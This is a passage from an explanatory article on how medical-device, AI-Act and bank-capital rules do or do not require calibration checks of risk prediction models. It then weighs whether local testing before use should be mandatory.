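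Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators and hospitals also use the tool, for instance before buying a model. They describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as "largely unregulated and non-standardised", and nobody is required to use the tool.

### Medical devices and high-risk AI

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the market after the maker shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The general rules don't require a calibration test, though the FDA can demand specific performance tests for some types of device. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for makers on testing AI devices and monitoring them after sale, but FDA guidance is not binding.

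Makers must also report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Miscalibration will seldom lead to such a report, because a single outcome almost never shows that a predicted probability was wrong. Some risk calculators are not regulated as devices, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can review the basis for the advice themselves.

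A separate American rule from 2024 covers predictive tools that come with certified health-record software. Suppliers must tell users about each tool's "validity", including in local data, but may say that no local result is available. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping this requirement.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to show clinical performance, and an independent body assesses most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Diagnostic devices must have "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability", and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy. The information the regulation requires about calibration concerns adjusting a device so that it works properly. Manufacturers must keep collecting performance data after sale, but the regulation doesn't require them to compare predicted risks with observed frequencies.

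The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices, credit scoring of individuals and some tools that assess the risk of reoffending. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life, and makers must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. The article does not define accuracy, mention calibration or set a minimum. The maker of a heart-risk model could declare a good AUC without telling users that the model's predictions were far too high, as NICE Framingham's were.

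Other articles of the Act require monitoring after sale and testing before it, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. The data must reflect the setting where people will use the system, but no article requires a test at each site. Makers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance. The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest.

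### The duty on banks

Banks in the EU that calculate capital from their own estimates of borrowers' default probabilities must follow Article 185 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which implements the Basel rules. They must regularly compare the estimate for each grade of borrower with the observed default rate, and update the analysis at least once a year. If the default rate falls outside the expected range, the bank has to find out why. If defaults stay above expectations, it has to raise its estimates.

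This amounts to a binned calibration test on the bank's own borrowers. The regulation gives no numerical tolerance, so each bank sets its own standards, which supervisors can challenge. The European Central Bank also asks large banks to report the result of a Jeffreys test. After D defaults among N borrowers, the test describes the true default probability with a beta distribution,

Beta(D + ½, N − D + ½),

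and calculates the chance that it is no higher than the bank's estimate. With 30 defaults among 1,000 borrowers and an estimate of 2%, the result is about 0.02, which suggests that the estimate is too low.

The test wrongly assumes that defaults are independent. Under the correlation Basel assumes for home loans, a correct long-run estimate of 2% would produce a p-value below 0.05 in more than one year in five, so a supervisor can't treat each failure as proof of miscalibration. The test also detects only estimates that are too low. That suits a regulator concerned about too little capital, but it wouldn't protect patients, because predictions that are too high can harm them too.

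| | Names calibration? | Sets a tolerance? | Requires a local test? | Requires repeat tests in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (voluntary unless a journal requires it) | As an example | No | No | No |
| PROBAST+AI (voluntary) | As an example | No | No, but asks whether the patients match the intended use | No |
| US device rules (law) | Not as a general requirement | No | No | No general duty |
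| US health-record rule (law, with repeal proposed) | No, asks for "validity" | No | No, only disclosure of any result | No, only disclosure of how validity is monitored |
| EU Medical Device Regulation (law) | Only for adjusting devices | No, the maker states the limits of accuracy | No | Monitoring, but no calibration test |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (law) | No | No, accuracy must be "appropriate" | No, but data must reflect the setting | Monitoring, but no calibration test |
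| EU bank capital rules (law) | In substance | No number, only an "expected range" | Yes, on the bank's own borrowers | Yes, at least yearly |

### Should a check before use be mandatory?

Users often fail to notice miscalibration, as the experiment with city photographs showed. Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2019 that models ideally need continued local monitoring, because hospitals differ in ways that the predictors don't fully capture. Checking a model before use also lets the hospital compare its predictions with outcomes that the model did not influence, because the predictions have not yet changed anyone's treatment.

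Skipping the calibration check can do harm beyond individual patients. In *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) warn that a heart-surgery score that ranks patients well but gives the wrong numbers can cause some patients to miss a beneficial operation and distort comparisons between hospitals. Suppose hospitals are compared by dividing actual deaths by predicted deaths, and the score predicts a 2% risk for low-risk patients, of whom 1% die with average care, and an 8% risk for high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. An average hospital that treats only low-risk patients will have half the predicted deaths, while an equally good hospital that treats only high-risk patients will have 25% more than predicted.

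Regular updates can also happen without a legal requirement, as in heart surgery. In the United States, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons periodically re-estimates its risk scores, but it can draw on a database with hundreds of thousands of operations. A single hospital would have to define the outcome, find it in its records and link it to each prediction, then repeat that work for every model it uses.

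Many hospitals also have too few patients to check calibration reliably. Suppose a rule required 95% confidence that the actual number of cases was between 80% and 125% of the predicted number. For a fairly rare event, even a perfectly calibrated model would need about 210 cases to have an 80% chance of passing. A hospital with 40 sepsis cases a year would need more than five years of data.

A laxer rule could fail a model only when the difference was statistically significant, but models would then pass more easily when tested on small samples. For example, a model that predicts 28 cases where an average of 20 occur would pass about 70% of the time. Hospitals could pool their patients to get a larger sample, but pooling can hide predictions that are too high at one hospital and too low at another. Of the 89 cancer studies with an external validation, 31 used data with such groupings, and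 none examined whether performance differed between centres or subgroups.

Testing also delays the benefit to patients when a model is better than current practice. When outcomes appear within days, a hospital can avoid most of the delay by running the model on past records, as four American health systems did when they tuned Epic's second sepsis model. This works less well for ten-year risks, which need much older records.

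Passing a calibration test can also create false confidence. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." A pass is evidence only about the kinds of patients tested and the period they came from. Because even an uninformative model can be calibrated, a sensible rule would also require evidence that the model improves decisions, such as its net benefit at the thresholds doctors use.

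German banks' official estimates were too low despite the required comparison, and the capital rules gave the banks a reason to keep them low. A vendor that tests its own model has a similar conflict of interest. Independent testing or mandatory publication of the results would reduce that conflict. Independent testing is uncommon in the cancer literature, where 78 of the 89 studies with an external validation tested a model developed in the same study.
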